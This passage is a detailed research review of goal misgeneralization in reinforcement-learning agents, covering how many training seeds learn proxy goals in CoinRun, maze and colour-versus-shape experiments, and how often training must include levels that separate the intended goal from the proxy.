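None of these experiments gives a seed fraction or a score for each seed. For the first three, "several seeds" comes from Langosco and colleagues' remark that behaviour was "consistent across multiple random seeds". The remark shows that they trained more than one agent for each experiment and saw no conspicuous exception, but not that exceptions are rare. "Multiple" could mean two, and if both seeds learned the proxy, the true fraction of seeds that do so could still be as low as 16%. Langosco and colleagues also don't say how different an agent would have to be for them to call its behaviour inconsistent.

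Mini and colleagues describe 15 maze networks that Langosco and colleagues trained, one for each size of the region where the cheese could appear. The smallest region is the single corner square, so only one of these networks was trained with the cheese always in the corner. Langosco and colleagues may have trained others that way that are not in the set, but later work on the maze networks gives no sign that there were many.

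Shah and colleagues' CoinRun replication is more informative, even though it reports only a mean. For each of the ten seeds, they tested the version of the agent that had earned the highest average reward in periodic evaluations during training. Suppose running right earns an average of 5 out of 10 by accident. If nine agents ran right and the tenth always found the coin, the mean would be 5.5 with a visible coin. With an invisible coin, the tenth agent would lose its advantage and the mean would drop to about 5. A half-point difference should be noticeable over 1,000 episodes, but they found the two means nearly identical.

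Therefore, probably none of the ten agents was a strong coin seeker. A weak preference in one or two of them could still go unnoticed, or an agent that avoided coins could cancel out one that liked them. If all ten did learn to run right, the true fraction of agents that learn to do so under this training recipe is probably at least 69%. A report of only "multiple random seeds" would support a much weaker conclusion.

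The apples-and-shields experiment also began with ten seeds for each episode length, but Shah and colleagues discarded the best and worst performers before evaluating the rest. This gives a more stable estimate of typical behavior but can hide unusual agents. If only one agent had learned to ignore shields once the monsters were gone, it might well have been the best performer, and the published mean would then exclude it. For the tree gridworld, they show one randomly chosen run in detail and report that runs with other seeds showed the same phenomenon.

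In another experiment, they took an agent that another team had trained to visit coloured spheres in the right order, alongside a partner that always knew that order. They then paired it with a partner that went to the wrong spheres, and the agent kept following even as its penalties mounted. They evaluated each pairing with 100 random seeds, which varied the tests rather than the training. Because they tested a single trained agent, the experiment doesn't show what a second training run would have produced.

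The CoinRun results are consistent, although the counts are small. Three groups trained agents with the coin always at the end of the level, using two algorithms and quite different networks, and none reports an agent trained this way that reliably went after a displaced coin. An even split between the two goals is very unlikely, at least for Shah and colleagues' recipe.

A small minority of coin seekers is much harder to rule out. If one seed in ten learned to seek the coin, a batch of ten seeds would contain no coin seekers about 35% of the time, and a batch of three would contain none about 73% of the time.

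## What happens when one recipe is repeated hundreds of times?

Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained more than 1,000 agents, at least 100 from each recipe, and scored each one separately. This let them see how much agents from the same recipe differ, which the CoinRun reports don't establish. They began by trying to reproduce an experiment in which Langosco and colleagues made an agent choose between a colour and a shape.

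### A yellow gem or a red line

The agent in that experiment learned to find a yellow diagonal line in a maze. The line's position was random, so the agent could not rely on heading for a corner. In the test, the maze contained a yellow gem and a red line instead. The agent occasionally got stuck in a corner, but it chose the gem in 89% of 102 episodes.

Ramanauskas and Şimşek call this result relatively weak, because the shrunken picture hid the line in about half the levels and the gem in about a fifth. Each square of a 25-by-25 maze is only two or three pixels wide in that picture, which leaves zero to four coloured pixels for the object inside it. In many episodes, the agent therefore couldn't see a red line to reject.

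An agent with no preference between the gem and the line would still take the gem in roughly 65% of levels, if it went to whichever object it could see and picked evenly when it saw both or neither. It can see the gem in 80% of levels and the line in 50%, which gives 50% + (80% − 50%)/2 = 65%. The observed rate of 89% over 102 episodes is about five standard errors above that. Langosco and colleagues also seem to have left out only the episodes in which the line blocked the way to the gem, and kept those in which the gem blocked the way to the line, which would raise the gem's share a little further. Their agent probably did favour the gem, but 89% is a poor measure of how strongly.

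An agent that often can't see its goal may also learn a way to search for it. Ramanauskas and Şimşek suggest "follow the left wall" as an example. In their own, simpler maze, some agents reached one of two invisible objects in only 38 steps on average, compared with 96 for random movement. The researchers don't know how those agents did it.

### One hundred agents, three lines

The simpler maze always has 5 by 5 squares and fills the whole picture. Ramanauskas and Şimşek redrew its objects in pure colours because the original red line had a few yellow pixels and the original gem was not quite the same yellow as the line. Touching either object ends the test episode. The first agent they trained there behaved like the original one. It reached the gem first in 81% of levels, which counts as a full preference in this maze.

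Ramanauskas and Şimşek then repeated that training run with 100 different seeds, for 10 million steps each, and tested all the agents. Most stayed competent and strongly preferred the yellow gem to the red line. Several were just as competent but had no preference. They don't give exact numbers for either group.

So far, the result agrees with Langosco and colleagues' remark that behaviour was consistent across seeds. If most seeds produce gem-seekers, a handful of runs will usually look alike.

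When a green line replaced the red one, many of the same 100 agents now preferred the line without any further training, while others still preferred the gem. For example, the agent trained with seed 3016 went to the green line, and the one trained with seed 3472 went just as competently to the yellow gem. With a blue line, all the agents preferred the gem again, though some became less competent.

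Suppose the designer had wanted an agent that seeks lines. By the red-line test, most of the 100 agents learned the wrong goal. By the green-line test, many learned the right one, and by the blue-line test, none did. Since the agents are identical in all three tests, a seed fraction depends on both the recipe and the test, and readers can't interpret it unless the paper describes the test objects. The red-line test also did not reveal a difference between seeds, because agents that made the same choice in that test made opposite choices in the next test.

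### Why a yellow line is two signals

A colour picture reaches the agent as three grids of numbers from 0 to 255, one for red, one for green and one for blue. Each grid is a *colour channel*. Yellow has no channel of its own. It is full red plus full green with no blue, and Ramanauskas and Şimşek compare this to hearing the note D as C and E played together. On a black background, where all three values are 0, the objects have these values:

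| Object | Red channel | Green channel | Blue channel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yellow line, yellow gem | 255 | 255 | 0 |
| Red line | 255 | 0 | 0 |
| Green line | 0 | 255 | 0 |
| Blue line | 0 | 0 | 255 |
| White line, white gem | 255 | 255 | 255 |

An agent looking for a yellow line can find it using the red channel, the green channel, or both. All three methods earn the same reward in training.

An agent that has come to rely on the green channel goes to a yellow gem rather than a red line, because the red line has no green in it and doesn't appear in that channel. To an observer, the agent seems to care about colour. When the choice is between a yellow gem and a green line, both objects appear equally bright in the green channel, and the green line looks exactly like the training line there. Ramanauskas and Şimşek hypothesize that the agents that chose the green line were the ones relying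 on this channel. An observer would now think that these agents care about shape. An agent that relies on the red channel detects only the gem in this second test and goes to it.

Colour alone is not quite enough for this explanation. If the agent had learned only "go to whatever is bright in the green channel", it would have no reason to prefer a green line to a yellow gem. It must also respond to the line's shape within that channel. Ramanauskas and Şimşek conclude that the misgeneralization happens mostly through colour. That may be right, but in their account the channel determines which objects the agent can see, and shape still affects which of those objects it prefers.

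If agents that rely on green prefer a green line to the gem, agents that rely on red should prefer a red line to the gem, but hardly any of the first 100 agents did. Ramanauskas and Şimşek attribute this to the textured backgrounds that Procgen put behind the mazes in training, which are not evenly balanced between red, green and blue. An object can therefore stand out in one color channel and be hard to see in another. A yellow line can even show up in the blue channel, as a dark mark on a brighter background.

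### The same choice on a black background

To test the explanation, they removed the textures and trained 100 new agents on plain black. Later groups changed the background again, or the colour of the line. Each combination is a separate recipe:

| Line in training | Background | Channels that show the line | Agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yellow | Textured | Red, green, blue | 100 |
| Yellow | Black | Red, green | 100 |
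| Yellow | Grey | Red, green, blue | 100 |
| Red | Black | Red | 100 |
| Red | Grey | Red, green, blue | 100 |
| White | Black | Red, green, blue | 512 |

On a black background, the red line and the green line gave much more similar results against the yellow gem. On grey, the difference between them disappeared, as Ramanauskas and Şimşek had expected, although more agents lost competence there. Both changes of background reduced the difference, which is fairly convincing evidence that the textures had caused the lopsided result. Part of the original preference for the gem therefore came from the background, which has nothing to do with the task.

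Ramanauskas and Şimşek then tested the channel explanation most directly, by having the agents choose between a red line and a green line. Both lines have the right shape but the wrong colour, and each contains one of the two signals that make up yellow. The black-background agents split roughly evenly between red and green. Many had no strong preference, which Ramanauskas and Şimşek take to mean that they had learned through both channels.

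Agents that preferred the red line lost some competence, while those that preferred the green line did not. Ramanauskas and Şimşek suspect that the colours of the maze walls, or possibly of the mouse that represents the agent, caused the difference.

The split is roughly even, but the agents' reliance on the two channels seems to vary by degree. If each seed simply picked red or green, the scores would cluster near 20% and 80%, with few in between, whereas a large group falls in the middle.

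An agent could also score near 50% by taking the red line in some kinds of level and the green line in others, rather than by using both channels equally. Dorn, Alex and Krueger report in *Goal Misgeneralization as Implicit Goal Conditioning* that agents in another simple environment generally pursued a mixture of the possible goals, often for no reason the researchers could identify. They propose that subtle features of the environment influence which goal an agent pursues. A maze agent's choice might similarly depend on which line is nearer or what lies next to it. Every agent played the same 1,000 levels, so one could test this by checking whether different middle-group agents choose red in the same mazes.

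### How much the channel accounts for

If the explanation is correct, an agent that strongly prefers the green line to the red line should also prefer the yellow gem to the red line, since it hardly sees red. Ramanauskas and Şimşek fitted a linear regression to the two preference scores of the black-background agents. The scores were related in the expected direction, with a correlation of about 0.75, so an agent's preference between the two lines accounts for 56% of the variation in how strongly agents favoured the gem (R² = 0.56). The researchers had expected a tighter fit.

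Measurement error can't explain much of the other 44%, because it is tiny compared with the differences between these agents. Some of the 44% may come from fitting a straight line to scores that flatten out at about 20% and 80%. Some may come from shape, if agents that rely on the same channel differ in how much their behavior depends on whether the object in it is a line.

Agent-8894, which Ramanauskas and Şimşek named after its seed, preferred the green line to the red line but the red line to the yellow gem. A preference for green should have led it to the gem, because yellow is bright in the green channel. They suggest that the agent learned both features and gives more weight to the line shape than to green. Of the agents they describe individually, it would best suit a designer who wanted an agent that seeks lines.

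Another 100 agents trained on a red line against a black background. The goal appeared in only one color channel, so the agents had no choice of channel, and Ramanauskas and Şimşek expected no goal misgeneralization. When tested with a yellow line and a red gem, which are equally bright in the red channel, the agents split roughly evenly between the two. The researchers say they cannot explain this.

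The agents may have differed in how they reacted to green. The yellow line contains full green, which no goal in their training had contained, and some agents from this group seemed to avoid green and blue lines in other tests. An agent that avoids green would choose the red gem over the yellow line, while one that ignores green would see a familiar line. If this is right, the agents that avoided the green line should be the same ones that chose the red gem. Ramanauskas and Şimşek ran the tests needed to check this, but they plot the results separately.

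This is the study's clearest choice between colour and shape. The red gem has exactly the same colour as the training goal, and the yellow line has exactly the same shape. Agents from about half the seeds chose the gem, and about half chose the line. The channel explanation accounts reasonably well for the agents that chose the line, but the seed evidently affects the choice more than the channel does.

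### Outliers among 512 seeds

After noticing odd dots in several of their plots, Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained 512 agents from a single recipe to look for more. The goal was a white line on black, which is visible in all three color channels and so gives agents more ways to solve the task. They tested each agent on 11 pairs of objects, with 1,000 levels per pair, and recorded its preference and mean episode length for each pair, which gave 22 numbers per agent. They then searched these numbers using clustering, outlier detection and sorting.

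The best-known outlier is Agent-439, the only one of the 512 agents to strongly prefer a white gem to a yellow line while remaining highly capable. Reliance on the blue channel probably doesn't explain this preference, even though a white gem contains blue and a yellow line on black does not. Agent-1278 and Agent-410 both very strongly preferred blue lines, but neither combined a strong preference for the white gem with high capability.

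Several of the others look like extreme cases of relying on only some colour channels. Agent-56 and Agent-3824 did not prefer the white line they had trained on to a yellow one. White and yellow differ only in the blue channel, which these agents seem to have ignored. Agent-1278 did very badly when it had to choose between a red and a green line, as one would expect if it looked only for blue. Agent-410 preferred blue just as strongly, so the two would be hard to tell apart in any test that included a blue line, but it handled the red-green choice well.

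Some of the oddities concern capabilities rather than goals. Agent-2875 did worse than random movement when both lines had a single-channel colour (red, green or blue). Agent-9510 lost much of its skill when the maze contained two white lines, which is rather strange because it had learned to find a white line. Agent-6406 seemed to prefer cyan to yellow, yellow to purple, and purple to cyan, but its preferences were so close to even that Ramanauskas and Şimşek attribute the cycle to chance.

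The researchers describe such outliers as occurring on a scale of 1 in 500, but that figure is uncertain. If Agent-439's behaviour has a fixed probability under this recipe, one case in 512 gives an exact 95% interval from about 1 in 20,000 to about 1 in 90. The researchers also picked out the behaviour after looking at the data, and with 22 numbers for each of 512 agents, some agent was bound to be the most unusual in some respect. Testing on 1,000 levels is enough to establish a strong preference like Agent-439's, but the search is better evidence that rare goals exist than of how rare any of them is. The researchers' list of outliers names ten of the 512 agents, so being unusual in some way is more common than any one of these behaviours.

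If one seed in 512 behaves like Agent-439, even a study with 100 seeds has only an 18% chance of including such an agent.

### When a colour channel counts as a goal

It is less clear that "misgeneralization" is the right word here than in CoinRun, where the displaced coin still earned the reward. In the line-and-gem test, the object rewarded in training is absent. Training rewarded neither yellow gems nor red lines, so whether the agent chose wrongly depends on what the designer intended. Langosco and colleagues accept this, and call the result goal misgeneralization only if the designer meant the agent to collect lines rather than gems.

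The roughly even split between red and green lines is even less like a split between an intended goal and a proxy. Both groups of agents pursue the wrong goal if the designer wanted yellow things and the right one if the designer wanted lines. The result shows that training left part of the agents' targets undetermined and that different seeds settled it differently, not that half of all seeds learn a proxy goal.

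The same difference could matter a good deal for self-driving cars. Ramanauskas and Şimşek suggest testing how these cars perceive red, yellow and green on a black background. A system that had learned to recognise yellow by its green component alone would have trouble telling a yellow light from a green one. The system's designer would consider that a proxy goal, and would need to know what share of seeds learned it instead of the intended goal.

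Two of the experiments come closer to the question a designer would normally ask. With textured backgrounds and a green line, many seeds followed shape and others followed colour. With a red line in training, about half followed each. Neither result has a published count, and both depend on the exact colours in the test. But they establish that one recipe can produce equally capable agents that pursue different objects, with a large share of seeds pursuing each.

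Ramanauskas and Şimşek also wonder whether a 5-by-5 maze is varied enough for an agent to learn any meaningful generalization. They expect more complex agents that work from images to show a real preference between colour and shape, even if the maze agents mostly do not. This objection is serious, because an agent that only has to find the one bright mark in a tiny maze hardly needs anything like a concept of a line. The original experiment used mazes of up to 25 by 25 squares, but its runs take so long that nobody is likely to repeat it hundreds of times soon.

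A brief search found no replication of the study, and no later work that trains hundreds of agents from one recipe and compares their goals. The closest work, by Brown and Young, has 298 maze agents but only one seed for each. They found that shape matters more than colour, the opposite of what the original yellow-line agent suggested. Their red, green and blue objects each occupy a single channel, so their agents never faced the ambiguity of yellow. They left out some blue goals because they considered red and blue interchangeable to the network. That is reasonable for an average over many agents, but the red-line and green-line results suggest that a single agent may favour one colour over the other because of its seed.

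Brown and Young's data contain some indirect evidence on how much the seed matters. They built a model that predicts an agent's preferences from the sequence of goals it trained on, using the same 57 fitted parameters for all 298 agents. When tested on a held-out quarter of the training sequences, the model predicted agents' preferences better than a uniform guess or several variants of the model did. It had no information about seeds, so it would have done badly if the seed had largely determined each agent's preferences. The seed could still account for much of the remaining error, and only further runs of the same sequences would show how much.

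## How does the split shift as training separates the goals more often?

Most of the agents described so far trained on levels that never separated the two goals, or did so too rarely to matter. When training includes distinguishing levels, an agent that follows the proxy loses reward on them, and the updates start to discourage that behaviour. Several experiments vary how often these levels appear. They report averages over episodes or seeds, so their curves show how typical behaviour changes with α, but not directly how many seeds switch goals.

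### More layouts and more situations

Training on more levels does not help if no level separates the goals. Langosco and colleagues point out that Procgen's levels already vary a great deal, and that this variety alone did not prevent goal misgeneralization. Shah and colleagues used about a thousand times as many CoinRun levels and got the same result. Each new level gives the agent practice at jumping and dodging, but an agent that seeks the coin and one that runs right earn the same reward.

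Variety in training helps when it makes the two goals require different actions, and longer episodes can provide it without new levels. Shah and colleagues lengthened the training episodes in their apples-and-shields gridworld from 25 steps to 100, so agents also spent time in grids where the monsters were gone and shields were useless. When tested for 200 steps, these agents behaved almost identically to agents trained on 200-step episodes. Once the monsters were gone, they picked up shields at about the rate of an agent moving at random.

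The grid, the reward and the network were the same at every episode length. Because α counts levels, it doesn't change when episodes get longer, even though longer episodes contain more steps in which the two goals require different actions.

### Coins and cheese in new places

Langosco and colleagues trained CoinRun agents with the coin placed randomly in different shares of the training levels. Agents trained with 2% random coins missed the coin and ran to the end much less often than those trained with 0%, and larger shares reduced this further. If these runs used the default set of 100,000 levels, 2% is 2,000 levels. The researchers tried no share between 0% and 2%, so the improvement could begin well below 2%.

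The standard agent of Armstrong and colleagues, which trained without random coins, missed about 41% of them in testing. If 2% of training levels had random coins, an agent like it would lose only about 0.02 × 0.41, or 0.8%, of the available reward by running right in every level. That loss was evidently enough to change what the agents trained with 2% random coins did in many test episodes.

These are episode rates, and Langosco and colleagues don't give the number of seeds at each share. The remaining failures at 2% could therefore have come from a few agents or from all of them.

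Shah and colleagues widened the range of possible coin positions leftwards from the end of the level, again averaging over ten seeds. Agents trained with coins in the rightmost 20% of the level later found coins anywhere in it. The researchers call this mild diversity. The range is narrow, but these levels often separate the goals. The coin's position varied in steps of 10%, so a range from 80% to 100% has three possible positions, and two of them are short of the end. By that count α is about 0.67, although an agent running right would still touch many of these coins by accident.

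We can therefore learn little from their result about how rare levels that distinguish the goals can be. But it does show that an agent can learn from a coin near the end of a level to seek coins much farther left, in places where it never saw one in training.

The same approach worked less well in a maze. Langosco and colleagues placed the cheese at random within a region at the top right and increased the region's size from 1 to 16. Agents trained on larger regions did better in tests where the cheese could be anywhere in the maze, but they kept using location as a proxy until the region was quite large. The researchers found this somewhat surprising, because going to the corner no longer reliably earned the reward.

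If we ignore walls, cheese placed at random in a region of c by c squares is outside the corner square in 1 − 1/c² of the levels, which is 75% for a two-by-two region and 96% for a five-by-five one. For the proxy "go to the corner square", α is therefore high even when the region is small. But another proxy, "go to the top right and then look for the cheese", earns nearly full reward in all of these levels. Each value of α refers to a particular proxy, and training that penalises one proxy may not penalise a similar one.

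Shah and colleagues' CoinRun agents could have learned an equivalent rule, which is to run to the last fifth of the level and then look for the coin, but on average they did not. This may be because a CoinRun agent passes near most coins on its way right, so a habit of grabbing nearby coins carries over to the rest of the level. In a maze, by contrast, the agent may have to choose a branch while the cheese is still far away.

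Mini and colleagues describe one maze network for each region size, so we cannot tell from these networks how much the seed matters. A difference between neighbouring sizes could come from the region or from the seed.

### Three gridworlds and a wide range of α

Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested much smaller values of α than anyone before them. They built three gridworlds modelled on Langosco and colleagues' games and wrote two level generators for each, one for distinguishing levels and one for the rest. Each training level came from the distinguishing generator with probability α. They varied α from 0.00001 to 0.1 and also trained agents at 0 and 1 for comparison.

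In all three games, a mouse moves through a 13-by-13 grid where each square has a 25% chance of being a wall:

- In the corner maze, the cheese is in the top-left corner in non-distinguishing levels and at a random spot in the others.
- In the dish maze, the cheese lies on a dish in non-distinguishing levels and apart from it in most of the others. Touching the dish ends the episode, so an agent that goes there first never gets the cheese.
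- In keys and chests, non-distinguishing levels have three keys and ten chests, and distinguishing ones have ten keys and three chests.

The researchers' ordinary training method, which they call *domain randomization*, draws new levels from the same mixture throughout training and updates the agent with PPO. They then measured the average return, or total reward, on 256 distinguishing levels. This return dropped when α fell below a threshold that differed between games.

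| Game | Seeds per condition | Training steps | α at which ordinary training avoided the proxy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corner maze | 8 | 200 million | About 10% |
| Dish maze | 3 | 200 million | About 1% |
| Keys and chests | 5 | 400 million | About 10% |

Agents trained below these thresholds kept their skills but pursued the proxy. The only agents that did badly in non-distinguishing levels were those trained on keys and chests with α at 1. They had never seen a level with few keys and many chests, so their training had the opposite imbalance to the original one.

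Even a small α can produce many distinguishing levels. In each round of training, the agent plays 256 games in parallel for 128 steps each. If each game uses one new level per round, 200 million steps cover about 1.56 million levels. About 16 of these are distinguishing at an α of 0.00001, and about 15,600 are at 0.01. The corner-maze agents still misgeneralized at 0.01, despite meeting thousands of levels in which going to the corner did not get the cheese.

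Another experiment varied where the cheese could appear in the corner maze's distinguishing levels, from a small region around the corner to the whole grid. Ordinary training did badly at every region size, so the experiment can't show whether a larger region would help an ordinary agent if distinguishing levels were common enough.

### Why 2% in CoinRun and 10% in a maze do not conflict

The figures differ partly because they describe different things. Langosco and colleagues report a large improvement at 2%, the smallest non-zero share they tried, and further improvement at larger shares. Abdel Sadek and colleagues report roughly where the average return on distinguishing levels begins to fall as α decreases. A training recipe could improve greatly at 2% and still need a larger share to reach its best performance. Abdel Sadek and colleagues also say that 2% prevents goal misgeneralization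 in CoinRun, which is stronger than Langosco and colleagues' wording.

The games also differ in how easily an agent can learn the proxy. Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested this directly in the dish maze, which the agent sees as a stack of grids, each marking the position of one kind of thing. In the main experiments, one grid showed the cheese and six identical grids showed the dish, which made the dish easier to learn from. With one dish grid instead of six, ordinary training was somewhat robust even at small values of α. Adding dish grids made the agents considerably more likely to go for the dish.

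That experiment changed neither the levels nor the reward lost by choosing the dish, so the threshold must depend on more than α. There is no reason to expect CoinRun and the corner maze to have the same threshold.

The reward lost by following the proxy does not explain the gap between CoinRun and the corner maze. In the corner maze, about 18% of the non-distinguishing levels and 7% of the distinguishing ones have no route to the cheese. Ignoring the small discount for slower routes, the available reward at an α of 0.01 is about 0.99 × 0.82 + 0.01 × 0.93 = 0.82 per level. An agent that never got the cheese outside the corner would lose 0.0093 per level, or about 1.1% of the available reward. That is slightly more than the 0.8% estimated for CoinRun at 2%, yet the corner-maze agents kept the proxy.

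Time spent in levels that separate the goals may explain some of it. A CoinRun agent that runs past the coin usually stays at the end wall until the time limit, while an agent that gets the coin finishes early. Levels where the agent misses the coin could therefore take up much more than 2% of the training steps. Abdel Sadek and colleagues replace their levels after a fixed number of steps, so a maze where the agent misses the cheese probably takes up no more of the training than any other.

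The training settings differ too. Langosco and colleagues set the learning rate, which controls the size of each update, ten times as high as Abdel Sadek and colleagues did. Their reward for varied actions was also ten times as large as in the two cheese mazes. More varied actions could help an agent find a displaced coin by chance and learn from it. But keys and chests used the same larger reward as CoinRun and still needed about 10%, so this setting alone is not enough to explain the difference.

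### What nearly optimal training permits

Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove a theorem about why rare distinguishing levels may fail to correct an agent. It assumes that returns lie between 0 and 1 and that training stops at some policy whose average return is within ε of the best possible. Let β be the share of distinguishing levels after training, and let C be the margin by which some proxy-optimal policy falls short in each of them. Theorem 1 then says:

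If α ≤ ε, at least one policy has a training return within ε of the best, but after training it is optimal for the proxy and its true return is more than βC below the best possible.

The proof constructs a policy that follows the proxy everywhere. Take α = 0.01. In 99% of training levels, following the proxy is also optimal for the true goal, so the policy loses nothing. In the other 1%, it earns at least 0, while the best policy earns at most 1. Its average loss is therefore at most

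0.99 × 0 + 0.01 × 1 = 0.01.

If training stops anywhere within 0.01 of the best return, it can produce this policy. If every level after training is distinguishing and C is 0.5, the policy loses more than 0.5 on average, which is at least fifty times its largest possible loss in training.

The theorem shows that training can produce such a policy, but not in what fraction of seeds, because Abdel Sadek and colleagues deliberately leave inductive bias out of the proof. Cheese seekers pass the same standard at every value of α. At an α of 0.0001, one training recipe could produce only cheese seekers and another only corner seekers without contradicting the theorem.

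It also doesn't follow that an agent is safe as soon as α exceeds ε. Suppose following the proxy costs L in each distinguishing level, and an agent does so in a share q of them. Its average loss in training is αqL. To stay within ε of the best return, it needs

q ≤ ε / (αL).

With ε = 0.01 and L = 1, this allows an agent to follow the proxy in every distinguishing level when α is 0.01, in half of them when α is 0.02, and in a tenth of them when α is 0.1. If following the proxy loses less return, the agent can follow it more often. For these values, no seed that reaches the required return can follow the proxy in every distinguishing level once α is above 0.01. However, PPO is not guaranteed to get that close to the best return with every seed.

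Longer training should reduce ε and so lower the threshold. Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested this in the dish maze by extending ordinary training from 200 million steps to 1,500 million, again with three seeds. At an α of 0.001, the agents gradually stopped misgeneralizing after the first 200 million steps. At lower values of α, the extra training brought diminishing returns, and 1,500 million steps were not enough to stop the misgeneralization.

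This may partly reflect how few distinguishing levels the agents had met. By the earlier arithmetic, a run of 1,500 million steps at an α of 0.0001 includes about 1,170 of them. A run at 0.001 includes about 1,560 in its first 200 million steps, and those agents were still misgeneralizing then. So the agents in the long runs at 0.0001 had met fewer distinguishing levels than the agents at 0.001 had met before they began to improve.

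### Does each seed flip, or do all agents shift together?

When the average return in levels that separate the goals has risen halfway, every agent may be halfway through the same gradual change. Alternatively, each seed may have its own threshold, and half of the seeds may have passed theirs.

The average return could follow the same curve whether all agents shift together or each seed flips at its own threshold. In the first case, the fraction of seeds that a majority rule classifies as proxy learners drops from one to zero at the midpoint. In the second, it falls as gradually as the average return rises. One can infer the seed fraction from the average return only in the second case, after allowing for accidental contact.

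The spread between seeds can distinguish these cases. If every agent were all-or-nothing, the most even splits would give these bands, measured as a share of the highest achievable return:

| Game | Most even split | Distance from the mean to each edge of the band |
|---|---|---|
| Corner maze | 4 and 4 | 0.18 |
| Keys and chests | 3 and 2 | 0.22 |
| Dish maze | 2 and 1 | 0.27 |

Abdel Sadek and colleagues show their bands as shading on plots and do not list the widths, so a reader would have to measure them. At values of α where the mean is well away from both extremes, a band much narrower than in the table would mean that the agents did not split into pure cheese seekers and pure proxy followers. A wide band would be harder to interpret, especially in the dish maze, where one unusual agent out of three can produce it.

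A mean near the bottom of the scale is informative even without the band, as it was for Shah and colleagues' CoinRun agents. If one of eight corner-maze agents reliably sought the cheese, it would raise the mean by about an eighth of the achievable return. If the mean exceeds the score from accidental contact by less than that, none of the eight reliably seeks the cheese.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues came closest to a per-seed result in corner-maze tests where they moved only the cheese. At each value of α, they tested the agent from the first of the eight seeds. Agents trained with a higher α generally reached the cheese in more of the squares. Some agents reached it in some squares but not others, which doesn't look like a complete switch from one goal to the other, although a few of the successes may be accidental contact. An agent from another seed at the same α may also have already learned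 to find the cheese everywhere.

Mini and colleagues' maze network and the agents that Shah and colleagues trained on short episodes also fell between the two extremes.

The longer runs in the dish maze offer a weaker hint. If each of the three agents had flipped completely at some point in training, their average return at any time could only have been none, one third, two thirds or all of the achievable return. Abdel Sadek and colleagues describe the improvement at an α of 0.001 as gradual, which suggests that individual agents changed gradually. But they tested the agents only every 100 million steps, and three separate flips could look gradual at that spacing.

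On this evidence, agents probably shift gradually, at least in mazes. Seeds may differ in how far they have shifted at a given α, so near the threshold a majority rule could classify some seeds as having learned one goal and some the other. Nobody has measured how wide the range of α is where this happens.

A brief search found no experiment from 2025 or 2026 that reports results for individual seeds across a range of α. Ramanauskas and Şimşek scored every agent separately, but their training mazes contained only one object, so no training level separated its colour from its shape. Scoring agents separately at several values of α would be feasible. An ordinary training run in the corner maze takes about 40 minutes on one graphics processor, so 50 seeds at each of five values would take about 170 hours, compared with about 1,200 for Abdel Sadek and colleagues' main experiments.

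### Training on the levels where the agent falls short

A designer can let the training method look for distinguishing levels instead of adding them by hand. *Regret* is the best possible return in a level minus the agent's return. An agent that always goes to the corner has low regret when the cheese is there and high regret when it is elsewhere. Choosing levels with high regret therefore tends to pick out distinguishing levels, even if nobody has guessed the proxy.

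Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested two methods of this kind. Both estimate the agent's regret on newly generated levels, store the levels with the highest regret and train the agent on them. One, ACCEL, also makes small changes to stored levels and keeps the high-regret variants. Both can raise the share of distinguishing levels among those the agent trains on (the effective α) far above the share the generator produces.

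In the corner maze, all versions of both methods avoided the proxy at an α of 1%, but ordinary training did not. When ACCEL used the exact best return for each level, it was robust in all three games at every positive α tested, down to 0.001%. At an α of 0, there were no distinguishing levels to find, so ACCEL succeeded only when its changes to levels could create them, for example by moving the cheese.

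A second theorem supports the method by showing that if a policy's worst-case regret is within ε of the lowest possible, its average true return is within ε of the best for any mixture of levels. The theorem assumes that the agent can observe the whole level. *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design* (Beukman, Coward and colleagues, 2024) shows that once the agent reaches the regret bound on all levels, the method selects only levels where regret cannot fall further. Learning can then stall even if the agent could still improve on other levels.

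With keys and chests, estimating regret caused a different problem. Without the exact best return, the methods used the highest return the agent had ever achieved in the level. Chests are scarce in the distinguishing levels, so the agent rarely does well there by chance. If it has wasted time on surplus keys in every attempt, its latest return is about as high as its best one, and the estimated regret is too low. The methods then failed to favour distinguishing levels, and ACCEL did worse than ordinary training. Calculating the exact best return fixed this, but required checking 21,600 possible orders of collecting keys and chests for each level.

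## Why does a recipe favour one proxy, and when can the seed change the result?

When training never separates two goals, the reward doesn't determine which one an agent learns. Yet nearly all the CoinRun agents seem to have learned to run right, while the agents that Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained on a red line split about evenly between its colour and its shape. Something in the CoinRun recipe must favour running right. The red-line recipe seems to favour colour and shape more equally, so the seed has more effect on which one an agent learns.

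### Simpler, more frequent or easier to see

Langosco and colleagues expect agents to learn proxies that are easier to learn than the intended goal. A proxy might depend on simpler features, or on features that the network favours. It might also be *denser*, meaning that the agent achieves it more often. They did not test these expectations.

The post *Reinforcement Learning Goal Misgeneralization*, which records a discussion between two summer-school participants, Julian and Stefan, gives a reason why training might favour simple goals. A simple goal such as "go to the end of the level" should require particular values for fewer of the network's weights, leaving the others free to vary. In a network with only three weights, fixing one leaves a plane of solutions and fixing two leaves a line, so a training algorithm is more likely to end up on the plane. Julian and Stefan ran no experiments,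 but they suggested training a few hundred networks and analysing where they end up.

A commenter on the post suspected that the order in which a network learns things matters more. This would give the seed a larger role, because early luck could determine which of two features the network learns first if both are about equally quick to learn. The CoinRun results fit both explanations, since "go right" is simple and also starts to bring reward early in training.

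Langosco and colleagues give collecting keys as an example of a denser proxy. An agent that wanders at random picks up keys more often than it opens chests, because it needs a key to open a chest. But a skilled agent in the training levels opens one chest for every key, so this difference shrinks as the agent improves. Langosco and colleagues did not vary how often agents came across keys, so it remains a conjecture that density explains why agents learn the proxy.

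There is better evidence that visibility matters. Abdel Sadek and colleagues gave their agents extra copies of the grid that showed the dish, and the agents became more likely to pursue the dish. Ramanauskas and Şimşek changed the background behind their mazes, which changed how agents chose between a line and a gem. Both groups changed what the agent saw without changing the reward, so their results show that *salience*, or how readily a network learns to rely on a feature, can affect the choice of goal. Neither experiment establishes whether salience explains agents' behaviour in CoinRun.

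### Agents trained on coloured shapes

Brown and Young studied salience by training agents on many goals. The 12 goal objects combine three colours (black, red and blue) with four shapes (cross, diamond, plus and ring). Each maze is an 8-by-8 grid where on average a fifth of the squares are walls. The agent gets a reward of 1 for reaching the goal object and -0.1 for every other step.

The researchers trained one agent on each object for 3 million steps. They then made eight copies of each agent and trained each copy for another 3 million steps on a different red or black object. This produced 108 agents. They trained another 190 agents on sequences that included a *distractor*, a second object in the maze that gave no reward, for a total of 298.

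The tests added green objects and two new shapes, a circle and a hollow diamond. The resulting 24 objects form 276 pairs, and every agent faced all of them. Brown and Young gave each object a score for each agent and assumed that the agent chooses A over B with probability

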